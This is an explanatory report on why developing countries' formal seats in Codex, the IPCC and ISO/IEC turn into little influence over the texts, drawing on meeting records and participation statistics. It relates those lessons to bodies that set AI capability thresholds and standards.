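# Why developing states' seats on international expert bodies often carry little influence, and what would change that for AI

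## What does a seat on an expert body give a state, and what does it take to use one?

Governments send many technical questions to international committees of specialists. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses research on climate change. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and World Health Organization (WHO), sets food standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set standards for goods, machines and management methods. Most states belong to these bodies, and in Codex developing states far outnumber rich ones, but developing states have less effect on what the bodies write than their numbers suggest. The reasons matter again because governments are now building similar bodies to judge when an artificial intelligence (AI) system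 becomes dangerous.

In December 2012 the Codex committee on nutrition met in Bad Soden, Germany, with an agenda that included a revised text on packaged foods for infants who have started to eat alongside breastfeeding. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Report of the Thirty Fourth Session of the Codex Committee on Nutrition* (2012), 62 member countries attended. Benin sent one official, the head of a food-quality service in its agriculture ministry, who had the same right to speak as the American delegation. But the report does not list Benin among the governments that had commented in writing on the draft, nor Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire or Gabon, which also attended. It does list Ghana. When some delegations asked for a ban on genetically modified ingredients, Ghana's delegation explained that the working group had left one out because it had found no consensus and no scientific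 evidence.

Ghana could answer because the revision was largely its own project. It started the work in 2008 and led it until Codex adopted the text in 2013, according to *Revised Codex Alimentarius Guidelines on Formulated Complementary Foods for Older Infants* (2015). *The role of the Codex Alimentarius process in support of new products* (Zlotkin, Siekmann and colleagues, 2010), which the University of Ghana keeps in its repository, argued for changing the guidelines. The final text recommends smaller servings, to protect breastfeeding, and covers newer products such as small fat-based nutrient supplements. Nearby Benin got the same text. Its delegate may well have spoken in Bad Soden without being named, since the meeting report attributes many remarks only to "some delegations".

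An expert body is an international committee or panel that uses technical judgement to produce work such as assessments, standards or safety limits. A formal seat is a right to nominate members to such a body, or to attend, speak or vote in it. Influence is an identifiable effect on what the body studies, writes or decides, so attendance alone does not count. Technical capacity is the people, time, data, equipment, literature and institutions a state needs to contribute to technical work.

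The rights that come with a seat vary by body and type of membership. In ISO, participating members of a committee work on its standards and must vote on its official ballots, while observers may comment but need not vote. Each Codex delegation has one vote, regardless of its size. Sources also define "developing state" differently. Codex statistics divide members into developing and industrialised, while other counts use the World Bank's four income groups.

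### The steps from seat to influence

*Options for enhancing developing country participation in Codex and IPPC activities* (Slorach, Kedera and colleagues, for FAO, about 2010) separates decision making from decision shaping, which covers the science and drafting that come first. Developing states have the numbers to influence decision making but play a much smaller part in decision shaping. Codex usually adopts texts by consensus and takes silence as acceptance, so there is often little left to decide by the time the full membership meets. Seven steps lead from a formal seat to an effect on the text: nominating, attending, preparing a position, submitting data, drafting, holding a drafting role and following up at home.

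To nominate someone, a state needs a specialist whom the body will accept and whose employer will release them for the work. FAO and WHO choose the members of the separate scientific panels that Codex relies on for risk assessments. The IPCC picks its authors largely from people nominated by governments and observer organisations. A state can fail at this step by nominating no one, or by nominating a well-qualified specialist who has no time to spare. Slorach and colleagues list the shortage of experts with time for panel work among the main constraints.

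Attending takes money and travel permits, and it helps a state only if the same people keep coming. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's core standards, estimates that participants need 15 to 20 years to feel they understand its processes well. The World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations*, a chapter of its 2025 development report, cites that figure and adds that regular participants spend about nine hours a week on the work. In many developing states, officials expect to take turns at foreign meetings, and trained staff move to other jobs. Ghana attended the Codex nutrition committee in 2007, 2008 and 2009. Benin came in 2007 and 2009 but missed the 2008 session, where the committee agreed to consider how to take up the infant-food revision, according to the University of Reading's *Food Law News* (2008).

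A delegate also needs a national position to present. To prepare one, officials need papers that arrive in time and in a language they read, and a national office that gathers the views of ministries, scientists, companies and consumers. FAO lists a working contact point, knowledge of the rules and negotiating skill among the capacities a state needs. Without these capacities, the delegate listens or speaks from personal opinion. Better-equipped states can also have trouble preparing a position. At the 2012 meeting, a late proposal changed how the committee would grade scientific evidence. Brazil and Malaysia recorded reservations because they had no time to consult at home, but the committee went ahead.

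Submitting data matters most when an expert body's output is a number, such as a limit on pesticide residues. That limit depends on how farmers use the chemical and how much of the crop people eat, and both vary by country. A state needs laboratories, field trials and consumption surveys to produce this data, and without it the limit will reflect other countries' farms and diets. Cameroon has hosted one study of this kind, which estimated the pesticide residues that people in Yaoundé take in with their food. Slorach and colleagues report that most of the information behind Codex standards still comes from developed countries.

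Most drafting happens outside the full committee. At ISO, more than 2,500 working groups under 270 technical committees write the standards. To take part, a state needs a person who can offer wording early, in the working language, and defend it through several rounds. Contributions sent late or from a distance fare badly. The *Report of the Evaluation of the Codex Alimentarius* (Traill, Bedouin and colleagues, 2002), commissioned by FAO and WHO, found that a written comment with no champion in the room "generally receives scant attention". Developing members were least likely to attend the meetings where drafting took place. In 2008, about 25 per cent of them attended Codex's general committees, but fewer than 10 per cent attended working groups held as separate events, compared with 30 to 45 per cent of industrialised members.

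A drafting role, such as IPCC coordinating lead author, committee secretariat, convenor or working-group chair, controls the text. Its holder decides which comments reach the next version and when to end a discussion. In Codex, the country that hosts a committee chooses the chair and pays the cost. Traill and colleagues warned that, because Codex had not defined consensus, a forceful chair could push through a decision with barely a majority behind it. A state needs staff and a budget for years to hold such a role. Even then, a state that co-chairs a group can have little influence over the text if its partner's officials do the writing.

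The work continues at home after adoption. Regulators have to turn the text into rules, laboratories have to test against it, and an office has to keep records for the next revision. If only one official understands the subject, the state has to start over when that person changes jobs. The World Bank finds that countries tend to adopt the standards they helped to develop, and that those standards are more often among the best sellers there. This correlation does not show that participation leads to adoption, since countries presumably join committees whose standards they already plan to use.

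States do not have to take these steps in order. A state can submit data to a meeting it does not attend, and a regional partner can speak for it there. But failing at one step makes later ones harder. An official who arrives without a position or data has little to offer a working group, and working groups rarely choose convenors they have not seen at work.

### Why the texts reach states that did not write them

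Codex, ISO and IEC standards are voluntary, but two World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements, both in force since 1995, give them weight. The Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement) covers rules on food safety and on animal and plant health. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) covers most other product rules, including much of labelling. Traill and colleagues explain that WTO law presumes a national measure is consistent with these agreements if it conforms to the international standard. The SPS Agreement names Codex as the reference for food safety. The TBT Agreement refers to international standards in general, which includes those of ISO and IEC.

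The presumption helps states that follow the standard and leaves others open to challenge. In *European Communities – Trade Description of Sardines*, decided in 2002, Peru challenged a European rule that reserved the name "sardines" for one species. A Codex standard allowed sellers to use the name, with a qualifier, for other species, including Peru's. Peru won by relying on wording that a Codex committee had settled years before.

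*Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health* (Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) notes that national rules stricter than Codex may face challenges under trade law. *Policy implications of Codex Alimentarius guidelines on nutrition labelling* (Shats, Berasi and colleagues, 2025) reports that governments that put health warnings on the front of food packages have already met legal and trade threats. The trade agreements also give exporters less than they might hope for. Developing-country exporters told Traill and colleagues that importing countries often apply tighter limits than Codex does, and that these limits differ from market to market.

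The texts also enter domestic law directly. According to Boatwright and colleagues, low- and middle-income countries often copy Codex documents word for word, and any voluntary standard becomes compulsory once a statute refers to it. States with few specialists have the most reason to copy these texts, even though they are the least likely to have shaped them.

IPCC reports influence governments through diplomacy rather than trade law. The Paris Agreement requires governments to take stock of collective progress every five years, and the IPCC's assessments are a main input. The first stocktake, which ended in Dubai in 2023, adopted the IPCC's finding that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires a 43 per cent cut in global greenhouse gas emissions by 2030 from 2019 levels. Every government then negotiates around figures like this, including those whose scientists had no part in the modelling.

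The counterpart in AI policy is the capability threshold, a stated level of AI ability, or of a proxy such as the computing power used in training, at which extra safeguards or restrictions apply. A body that sets one has to decide which abilities count as dangerous, which tests reveal them and how much risk is tolerable. Those decisions may then shape the laws and contracts of states that took no part, and the terms on which they can buy AI services. A state that cannot run the tests cannot check the threshold either, a position similar to Benin's in 2012.

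### What researchers count

Headcounts are the most common measure of participation, because meeting reports list those who attended. Boatwright and colleagues used these lists to classify everyone who attended the Codex food-labelling committee between 2016 and 2023. An average of 61 countries attended each meeting. Of these, 47.9 per cent were high-income countries and 4.9 per cent, or about three per meeting, were low-income countries, which made up 14.3 per cent of the world's countries in 2016.

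Measured attendance depends heavily on the period covered and on whether one counts countries or people. Another study, *Baby food industry interference with infant feeding international regulation*, found that 134 of Codex's 189 members, or 71 per cent, attended the nutrition committee between 2009 and 2019, but fewer than half that number attended the 2012 session. Headcounts can also mislead because national delegations include company employees. China's delegation in 2012 had 18 members, seven of whom worked for companies such as Nestlé, Abbott and Amway. In the labelling committee, industry supplied 16.1 per cent of the people in national delegations, so a large delegation may reflect the involvement of a country's food companies as much as its government's.

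Counting roles gives a closer measure of influence, since a convenor handles the text. The 2012 session put India in charge of a working group on cereal foods for underweight children, with Botswana as co-chair, and New Zealand in charge of the one on follow-up formula, with France and Indonesia as co-chairs. A count of roles would give Botswana and Indonesia a drafting role each, whether or not their officials wrote anything.

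The number of interventions, or statements from the floor, can be a poor measure of a state's influence. In 2012 Malaysia objected by name to two decisions on nutrient reference values, and the committee adopted both. Malaysia would rank near the top in a count of interventions at that meeting, while a delegation that had settled its points in the working group would have had no need to speak. Codex reports also list the governments that sent written comments, but the lists don't show which comments the drafters used. Similarly, counts of data submissions show that a state can produce evidence, but not whether the scientific panel relied on it.

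Comparing successive drafts with what each state asked for is the nearest thing to a direct measure of influence. This is slow, and the records often do not show who prompted a change. In 2012, for example, the committee cut the suggested minimum of each vitamin and mineral in a daily ration of infant food from 70 to 50 per cent of the recommended intake, and its report names no delegation as the source. A match between a proposal and the final wording may also mean only that several states wanted the same thing.

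Comparing drafts also misses what a state kept out. The ban on genetically modified ingredients never entered the guidelines, so a comparison would not show the working group's decision or Ghana's defence of it. Ghana made its largest contribution even earlier, when it persuaded the committee to reopen a text that dated from 1991. That contribution can be found in the committee's list of new work.

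## Has a larger share of developing-country authors given them more say in IPCC reports?

The IPCC is a good test of whether a larger share of authors brings more influence, because its share from developing countries has grown so much. In 1990, when it published its first assessment, 11 per cent of its authors worked in the global south, according to *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* (Tandon, 2023), an analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief. In August 2025 the IPCC announced the 664 people who will write its Seventh Assessment Report, and said 51 per cent came from developing countries or countries with economies in transition (mainly Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union). There is much less evidence that authors from developing countries also have more say over the text. Most of it comes from surveys and personal accounts, because comparing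 drafts is slow even for a short Codex text and harder still for reports that run to thousands of pages.

### How the IPCC chooses its authors

Each chapter has two or three coordinating lead authors, who run the team and do the most to shape the draft. Lead authors write the sections, and review editors check that the team deals properly with reviewers' comments. Teams can also recruit contributing authors to supply a passage or a figure, but the IPCC leaves them out of a report's official citation. People in all of these roles are volunteers.

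Each government nominates people through a national focal point, often an office in the environment ministry or weather service, which collects applications and decides which to forward. Observer organisations can also nominate people, as can members of the Bureau, the 34 people governments elect to lead each assessment cycle.

The Bureau makes the final choice of authors. Its work is split among three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change (I), its impacts and adaptation to them (II), and mitigation, mostly cuts in emissions (III). According to the IPCC's *Report by Working Group II* (2025), each member of that group's Bureau picked 60 names from 1,541 nominations. The two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, used this long list to propose coordinating lead authors. The Bureau then built up the chapter teams over several rounds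 of comments and a final meeting in Geneva. In Working Group III, Bureau members began by ranking the nominees independently, according to the IPCC's *Report by Working Group III* (2025). Both groups had to weigh expertise, geography, gender and previous IPCC experience, but the rules do not set the relative weights of these criteria.

Many poorer countries used to nominate no one. Hughes, in *The Order of Scientific Assessment* (2024), cites an IPCC survey of focal points about the Fourth Assessment, published in 2007. Only half of those from developing and transition countries had nominated anyone, compared with more than 90 per cent of those from developed countries. Just 38 of 194 member states answered, and Hughes suspects the true figure was lower, since states that ignored the survey probably put less effort into nominations too. A well-staffed focal point can help get many authors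 selected. Britain's received 154 applications for the Fifth Assessment and forwarded them all, and 63 were accepted, a success rate of 41 per cent. In the next cycle the IPCC accepted about a quarter of nominees overall.

Some scientists bypass their focal point. One African author of the Sixth Assessment told Tandon that they never heard back from theirs and applied through an international organisation instead. Yamina Saheb, a French-Algerian energy analyst who works in Paris, first applied through France. The French focal point warned her of very tough competition and advised her to apply through Algeria, with French support. The IPCC selected her and lists her citizenship as Algerian and her country as France.

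By 2025 the gap in nominations had almost closed. The three working groups' figures add up to 3,771 nominations, of which 1,857, or 49 per cent, came from developing and transition countries. Across the three groups, the Bureau accepted 18 per cent of these and 17 per cent of the rest. These rates leave out countries that nominated no one.

### From one author per chapter to half

In the first assessment, Working Group I had one lead author each from Brazil, China and India, and none from any other developing country. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chair, thought that governments would not trust a report their scientists had no part in, and asked, "Don't you think global credibility demands global representation?" In 1993 the IPCC amended its procedures so that every chapter should have "at least one" lead author from a developing country, with financial support for at least one. Slade, Pathak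 and colleagues, who worked in the technical support units that ran the Sixth Assessment (2021–2023), write in *Back to basics for the IPCC* (2024) that the wording is now "at least one and normally two or more", and that the custom is to aim for an even split between developed and developing countries.

The written rule requires little. Working Group III's chapter teams for the Seventh Assessment have between 10 and 21 authors, not counting coordinating lead authors and review editors. Two people from developing countries would satisfy the rule and make up less than a fifth of even the smallest team. The higher share comes from custom, so a future Bureau could let it fall without breaking any rule. Ko Barrett, a vice-chair during the Sixth Assessment, told Tandon that there was no quota and that expertise came first. The current chair, Jim Skea, said in *We're not quite there yet*, a June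 2024 interview in African Arguments, that the IPCC was aiming for 50/50. He said the next priorities were the quality of participation and stopping a few countries from dominating their regions.

*(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?* (Standring and Lidskog, 2021) reports one participant's account of how a group balanced its author teams. Bureau members first voted for the people they thought best qualified. Support staff then proposed others to improve the regional mix, which brought the teams to about 80 per cent of their final size. The Bureau filled the remaining places by looking for missing disciplines. Authors chosen in the later rounds have the same formal role as those chosen in the first, but their colleagues may not treat them the same way. Some of Hughes's interviewees said that only half of an author team contributes meaningfully, then paused as if it were obvious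 which half they meant.

### What the 51 per cent counts

Tandon (2025), in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, found that 280 of the same 664 people, or 42 per cent, worked at institutions in the global south, while half were citizens of countries there. Counting people by workplace instead of citizenship therefore accounts for about eight of the nine points between 42 and 51 per cent. The last point comes from rounding and differences in categories. Tandon's global south covers Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, the Pacific islands and all of Asia except Japan, while the IPCC's category also includes some European countries.

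Eight points is a net figure of about 50 people, since scientists move in both directions. Of the 59 authors who work in Britain, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. Nine of the 29 Indian citizens work outside India, some of them in Nepal and Malaysia. Saudi institutions employ 13 authors, of whom only five are Saudi citizens.

Counting authors by workplace and by citizenship are both valid, but they measure different things. A Kenyan scientist at a British university uses a British library and earns a British salary, so workplace is the better guide to technical capacity. Citizenship may be the better guide to who knows how drought affects northern Kenya, though a Kenyan who left at 18 may know no more about that than a foreign colleague in Nairobi. Slade and colleagues say that Bureau members had to settle such questions case by case and found them politically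 sensitive.

The size of the IPCC's gain since the last cycle also depends on the measure. Its own figure rose by seven points, from 44 per cent in the Sixth Assessment to 51, while Tandon's rose by four, from 38 to 42. The comparison is rough, because the 38 per cent also covers synthesis report authors, but it suggests that part of the gain went to people already working in rich countries.

The working groups differ a good deal, as the figures for developing and transition countries show:

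| Working group | Sixth Assessment | Seventh Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| I, physical science | 97 of 230 (42%) | 88 of 193 (46%) |
| II, impacts and adaptation | 115 of 261 (44%) | 139 of 249 (56%) |
| III, mitigation | 109 of 226 (48%) | 113 of 222 (51%) |
| Total | 321 of 717 (45%) | 340 of 664 (51%) |

Between the Sixth and Seventh Assessments, the number of authors from developing and transition countries rose by only 19, while the number from developed countries fell by 72, from 396 to 324. Most of the increase in the developing-country share therefore came from the fall in developed-country authors. In Working Group I, the share rose even though there are nine fewer developing-country authors than last time. Part of the fall in developed-country authors came from the United States, which had 74 authors in the Sixth Assessment and has 55 in the Seventh, after the Trump administration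 disrupted the usual federal process for nominating them. The table's total for the Sixth Assessment is slightly below the 721 that the IPCC gives elsewhere, partly because the figures for Working Group I date from the first selection in January 2018.

The substantial gains were in Working Group II, which assesses damage from climate change, and they went mainly to Africa. The number of African authors in the group rose from 25 to 44, or from 10 to 18 per cent of the total, while the number from Asia fell from 42 to 32. The Bureau chose 23 per cent of African nominees for this group and 9 per cent of Asian ones. In Working Group I, which assesses the physics, Africa's share stayed at 11 per cent, according to the IPCC's *Report by Working Group I* (2025). Britain, the United States, Australia, Germany and China together employ 209 of the 664 authors, almost a third.

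These counts treat coordinating lead authors and review editors alike. Standring and Lidskog found that diversity had grown more slowly among senior authors than in the teams under them. The three working groups' reports on the Seventh Assessment do not break down the new appointments by role, so readers cannot tell from them whether this is still true.

Contributing authors are another useful check, because chapter teams choose them directly and the Bureau does not balance the list. In Working Group I's part of the Sixth Assessment, Africans were 9 per cent of appointed authors and 2 per cent of contributing authors, while Europeans were 39 per cent and 53 per cent. The United States supplied 105 contributing authors, China 26 and Brazil 9. Chapter teams mostly sought help from people in the countries that had always dominated the IPCC.

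### What happens inside the chapter teams

These figures on contributing authors come from *IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors' Survey* (Connors, Pirani and colleagues, 2023), which is also the most systematic evidence on how the work went. Early in 2022 the team sent 80 questions to all 234 of the group's authors and review editors, and 152 replied. Africans made up 9 per cent of those invited but only 3 per cent of those who replied, which is four or five people out of about 21. Almost all the coordinating lead authors answered (28 of 31), but only 65 per cent of lead authors did. The survey therefore overrepresents those who ran the chapters and provides little evidence about African authors, whose experience matters most here. Connors and colleagues add that authors who stopped contributing partway through probably did not fill in the survey either, so nobody knows why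 they left.

The survey did find one clear difference between richer and poorer countries. About 89 per cent of developed-country authors said some good had come of the move to online drafting that the pandemic forced in 2020, compared with 66 per cent of developing-country authors, a gap too wide to put down to chance. Developing-country authors also wanted training for coordinating lead authors, and work with the other two groups, to take place in person, while developed-country authors preferred to do both online. Some of the difference may reflect illness and lockdowns rather than remote work itself, but the result is a reason for caution about using video calls as a cheap way to include poorer countries. The problem has already come up in the current cycle. In 2026 Working Group III, half of whose authors come from developing and transition countries, met online because of travel restrictions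 in the Middle East, while the other two groups met in person, the Pacific news agency PINA reported.

Slade and colleagues report that some authors lacked reliable electricity or internet access, and that in some countries authors could not open Google Docs. Employers in the global south were also often less willing to release authors from other duties. Debra Roberts, a South African city official who co-chaired Working Group II in the Sixth Assessment, told Tandon that many practitioners had employers who saw IPCC work as a distraction from the job, and that practitioners with the fewest resources were most likely to drop out as the cycle went on.

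The worst of these obstacles was access to scientific papers, since an IPCC author's job is to read and assess them. Universities in rich countries pay for journal subscriptions that many universities elsewhere cannot afford. For the Sixth Assessment, the IPCC offered authors the library of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). They could not search it themselves, so they had to send requests to librarians and wait, and the library did not have all the papers they needed. Some asked colleagues in richer countries for copies. An author who relies on a colleague for papers finds it hard to challenge that colleague's reading of the evidence, because the colleague chooses which papers to send. Such an author also takes much longer to find a study that the rest of the team has missed.

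In March 2025 the IPCC's Working Group II and Utrecht University began giving authors from developing and transition countries direct access to journals, starting with those writing a special report on cities. Unless the IPCC extends the scheme, it will end in March 2027, while authors are still drafting the Seventh Assessment, whose first parts are not due until mid-2028. Journal access also does nothing for research published in languages other than English. In the Working Group I survey, only 20 per cent of those who answered the question said their chapter had assessed any non-English literature.

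Accounts of how colleagues behaved are harder to weigh. One lead author from the South-West Pacific told Connors and colleagues that the drafting of the summary for policymakers was "heavily dominated by Western European voices". The essay *Adverse Climate*, which Shobha Maharaj wrote with 20 other current and former IPCC authors, collects testimonies from the Sixth Assessment, mainly from Working Group II. It describes how authors from the global south, non-native English speakers and others were shut out of discussions, even on strictly scientific points. It attributes this to a "meritocracy myth", in which privileged scientists take credit for their success and overlook the advantages behind it. In the *FAQs* published with the essay, Maharaj warns against complacency over the 51 per cent figure, because more diversity on paper does not automatically give people more influence.

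These testimonies are good evidence that exclusion happened, but they cannot show how common it was. The 21 authors chose to take part, and people with a bad experience have more reason to do so. The essay includes no accounts from authors who felt their colleagues listened to them. Maharaj also co-wrote *Diversity in IPCC author’s composition does not equate to inclusion* (Caretta and Maharaj, 2024), so the two sources are not independent. On the other hand, several of the 21 are coordinating lead authors or lead authors in the Seventh Assessment, and Maharaj says they took personal risks by speaking out. People who gave up on the IPCC altogether are less likely to have taken part.

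A broader survey, which the IPCC's task group on gender presented in 2019, gave a result somewhere in between. It drew replies from 533 of about 1,520 participants, and 65 per cent of those who replied agreed that people from developing countries were able to contribute fully. When asked about obstacles of any kind, 55 per cent cited lack of time, the most common answer, and 31 per cent cited trouble with computers or research materials.

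### Shared training and shared networks

Even authors who face none of these obstacles may not bring a different view. *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues, 2016) examined where Fifth Assessment authors had trained and worked, and who had published with whom. American and British institutions dominated their training, including that of many authors from the global south. A small number regularly wrote papers together. The study concluded that a wider spread of nationalities might not widen the range of views on mitigation as much as people had assumed. *Narrowing the Climate Field* (Hughes and Paterson, 2017) argued that well-connected authors have the most power to define what counts as mitigation.

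This evidence is suggestive, but knowing where people studied and whom they wrote with does not show what they argued for in chapter meetings. Someone can take a doctorate in London and still disagree with their supervisor. Networks can also be a benefit. One of Standring and Lidskog's interviewees said that being in a network was the best predictor of publishing in high-profile journals, and that IPCC authorship could bring people into one. If so, some of the connections that Corbera and colleagues found may result from taking part in the IPCC.

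Selection reinforces the pattern because the Bureau looks at publication records. The working groups have used measures such as citation counts and the h-index, which combines how many papers a scientist has published with how often others cite them. The InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies, told nominees from developing countries that peer-reviewed publications were among the most important factors. Hughes objects that these measures reward access to English-language journals, most of them edited in the United States, as well as scientific ability. Some Bureaus have made allowances for this. One interviewee told Standring and Lidskog that Bureau members needed help to notice leading African researchers, whose academic scores did not reflect their standing.

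Authors also cannot assess research that does not exist. When African Arguments asked Skea about emissions scenarios that put a disproportionate burden on poorer countries, he replied that the IPCC assesses published work and does not do the modelling itself. He attributed the problem largely to the assumptions researchers feed into the models. An author from a developing country can usefully insist that a chapter state those assumptions plainly. But producing different scenarios takes modelling teams and money, which an IPCC appointment does not provide.

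### Is the progress real?

The IPCC has made more progress on including developing-country authors than its critics sometimes acknowledge. Its 2019 special report on land was the first with a majority of authors from developing countries. Almost two-thirds of the current Bureau, which picks the authors, come from developing countries. The IPCC has also paid for training in inclusive working, described in an IPCC (2026) progress report, and found funds for young researchers to assist coordinating lead authors from poorer countries. Maharaj's *FAQs* acknowledge much of this, including the new funding and better access to journals.

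Governments have their own say in IPCC reports, so a state can have real weight in the negotiations but few authors, or the reverse. Authors serve as scientists and do not speak for their states. Governments agree each report's outline and approve its summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. They also set the timetable, and Carbon Brief reports that China, India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have pressed for a longer one for the Seventh Assessment, arguing that developing countries need more time to review the drafts.

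Defenders of the IPCC also say that balance cannot be the only aim, because a chapter on ice sheets needs people who understand ice sheets. Slade and colleagues accept this and say that representation and the capacity to contribute have to go together. The two sides disagree mainly about how to recognise expertise. If publication records measure it well, each step towards balance may lower the quality of the reports somewhat, at least until more developing-country scientists have had the chance to publish. If the records partly reflect access to a good library and well-placed co-authors, the IPCC has been overlooking capable people, and better balance should improve the reports. The similar acceptance rates in 2025 do not show which is true, because the Bureau was selecting for balance as well as expertise.

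Concern for regional balance can get in the way of the work. During the Sixth Assessment, a minority of appointed authors, from all regions, contributed little or nothing. The working groups had a procedure for asking them to step down, but there was often too little time to complete it. Some Bureau members were also reluctant to change a team in case governments complained that it had become unbalanced. The inactive authors generally kept their places and their credit, and researchers from the same regions who wanted to do the work did not get the chance.

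## Who writes ISO and IEC standards, and who only votes on them?

ISO and IEC have no equivalent of the IPCC's Bureau, which can correct an unbalanced list of authors before the writing starts. Each country decides which committees to join, finds its own experts, and pays them or persuades an employer to. If a region sends nobody, the work goes ahead without it. ISO counts more than three-quarters of its members as developing countries, yet high-income countries send most of the delegates.

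The three-quarters figure uses a broad definition of "developing". The World Bank classifies 113 of ISO's 173 members (65 per cent) as low- or middle-income countries, so ISO must also count at least 17 high-income countries as developing.

### What each class of member may do

ISO admits one national standards body per country. It has 130 full members, 39 correspondent members and 4 subscriber members. Full members can vote on every draft standard and help govern ISO, and their fees rise with national income and trade. Correspondent and subscriber members pay small fixed fees. According to ISO's membership manual, which dates from about 2014, correspondent members could normally observe committees but not comment or vote, and subscribers could not even observe. In 2014 and 2015 ISO let both classes join up to five committees with the right to comment, vote and nominate experts. It still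 let only full members propose a new standard or hold a secretariat, chair or convenorship.

The IEC, which covers electrical and electronic technology, has full and associate members. Associate members receive the working documents but have limited voting rights and cannot hold management posts. Countries in neither class, most of them poor, can join the Affiliate Country Programme, which the IEC set up in 2001. They pay no dues, receive some standards free and may comment on drafts, but cannot vote.

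A full member chooses for each committee whether to participate or observe, and ISO strictly enforces participating members' duty to vote. According to CYS, the standards body of Cyprus, ISO makes a participating member an observer for a year if it misses one ballot on a late-stage draft or on the periodic review of an existing standard, or more than 20 per cent of a committee's internal ballots. The committee's working groups may then exclude that member's experts.

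### Where the content is settled

A standard usually begins when a full member proposes it. The committee's participating members vote on the proposal, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must name an expert to work on it. The experts write a working draft in a working group, which every project must now have under rules that took effect in October (ISO, 2026). Only participating members can nominate experts to this group, so observers have no expert there when it writes the first draft.

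When the working group is satisfied with the text, the committee circulates it as a committee draft, and members send written comments. The group answers these one by one, in meetings that can run for days. The next version is the draft International Standard, which the IEC calls a committee draft for vote. Any full member of ISO can vote on it, even from outside the committee. According to ISO (2026), the draft needs approval from at least 75 per cent of the members casting a vote. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must also approve it. A last ballot on the final draft uses the same thresholds but allows only editorial corrections.

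A small standards body can therefore vote on hundreds of texts that it had no part in writing. ISO counts a vote against a draft only if the member gives technical reasons, and it leaves abstentions out of the total. A body without a specialist to write those reasons can approve a draft or abstain, but it cannot effectively oppose one.

The AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, shows how early a state has to join the work to influence a standard. It sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and companies can pay an auditor to certify that they comply. It was written in SC 42, the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, which is the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42 formed an advisory group on the idea in October 2019, approved a study of the case for it in April 2020 and approved the project that October. ISO and IEC published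 the standard in December 2023. ISO's web page for SC 42 listed 31 participating members in December 2020, and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) gives 49 by September 2025. At least 18 of the 49 therefore joined, or rejoined, after the project had begun.

Wider participation need not slow the work much. The World Bank studied every standard ISO has published and found that each additional participating country was associated with about three more days of development. At that rate, twenty more countries would add two months to a process that typically takes more than two years. Standards also appeared three to four months sooner when a high-income country ran the secretariat. Both results are correlations, and high-income countries may run the committees with easier subjects or better-staffed members.

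### Participation in 2004

Morikawa and Morrison (2004), in *Who Develops ISO Standards?*, counted the participating members, secretariats and chairs of ISO's 188 technical committees for the Pacific Institute, a Californian research organisation. Their figures, in per cent, were:

| Region | Full members of ISO | Committee memberships | Secretariats | Chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 12 | 48 | 58 | 47 |
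| North America | 2 | 7 | 19 | 22 |
| Asia | 25 | 22 | 10 | 8 |
| Central and Eastern Europe | 15 | 13 | 3 | 2 |
| Africa | 30 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Central and South America | 14 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Oceania | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The remaining secretariats and chairs were vacant. Africa and Central and South America together had 44 per cent of ISO's full members but 7 per cent of committee memberships. Asia's 22 per cent is a weak guide to poor countries' participation because it includes Japan and South Korea. ISO created a committee on developing countries in 1961, but Morikawa and Morrison found no significant improvement in participation since then.

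They also studied attendance lists from the 1997 to 2003 annual meetings of TC 207, which writes the ISO 14000 standards on environmental management. Eleven African countries were participating members, 15 per cent of the total, but Africans made up only 3 per cent of those attending. The three North American members supplied 12 per cent. Asia sent 43 per cent, largely because it hosted four of the seven meetings, and more people came from whichever region was the host. The researchers saw this as a reason to hold more meetings in under-represented regions. That would be a cheap way to raise attendance, but it would not keep the same delegates coming back.

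### Participation now

The World Bank and ISO surveyed national standards bodies in 2025. Means and medians differ widely because a few very active bodies pull up the average in every income group:

| Country group | Bodies that replied | Committees joined, 2024: median (mean) | Delegates sent to committee plenaries, 2024: median (mean) | Delegates from the private sector | Delegates from the standards body itself |
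|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 13 of 24 | 3 (20) | 1 (9) | 20% | 49% |
| Lower-middle income | 28 of 42 | 5 (41) | 3 (14) | 16% | 54% |
| Upper-middle income | 34 of 47 | 48 (125) | 5 (65) | 23% | 42% |
| High income | 41 of 60 | 70 (228) | 58 (525) | 57% | 13% |

The Bank reports that low-income countries take part in 7 per cent of ISO's technical committees and high-income countries in 84 per cent. These shares appear to be averages per country, since they match each group's mean number of committees divided by ISO's total of 270. The typical low-income country's standards body takes part in three committees, or about 1 per cent. Nearly half of the low-income bodies did not reply, and they may be even less active.

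Multiplying each income group's average delegation by the number of its bodies that replied suggests that high-income countries sent almost nine in ten delegates, and low-income countries about one in 200. The best evidence that some countries mostly vote is in the upper-middle-income row, where the median body belonged to 48 committees but sent five delegates to plenary meetings all year.

Secretariats are also concentrated. SESEC's *Participation in ISO*, from a European project that follows standard-setting in China, gives counts for November 2021. Germany held 132 ISO secretariats, the United States 98, Japan 81, France 79 and Britain 77, together roughly three-fifths of the total. China came sixth with 68, up from 6 secretariats in 2000. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) calls China the most active participant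 in ISO and the IEC. In the IEC, six rich countries held about three-quarters of the secretariats, and China came seventh with 11. No other developing state ranked above China in either body, so India, Brazil and South Africa each held at most 68 in ISO and 11 in the IEC.

### What the duties cost: an illustrative example

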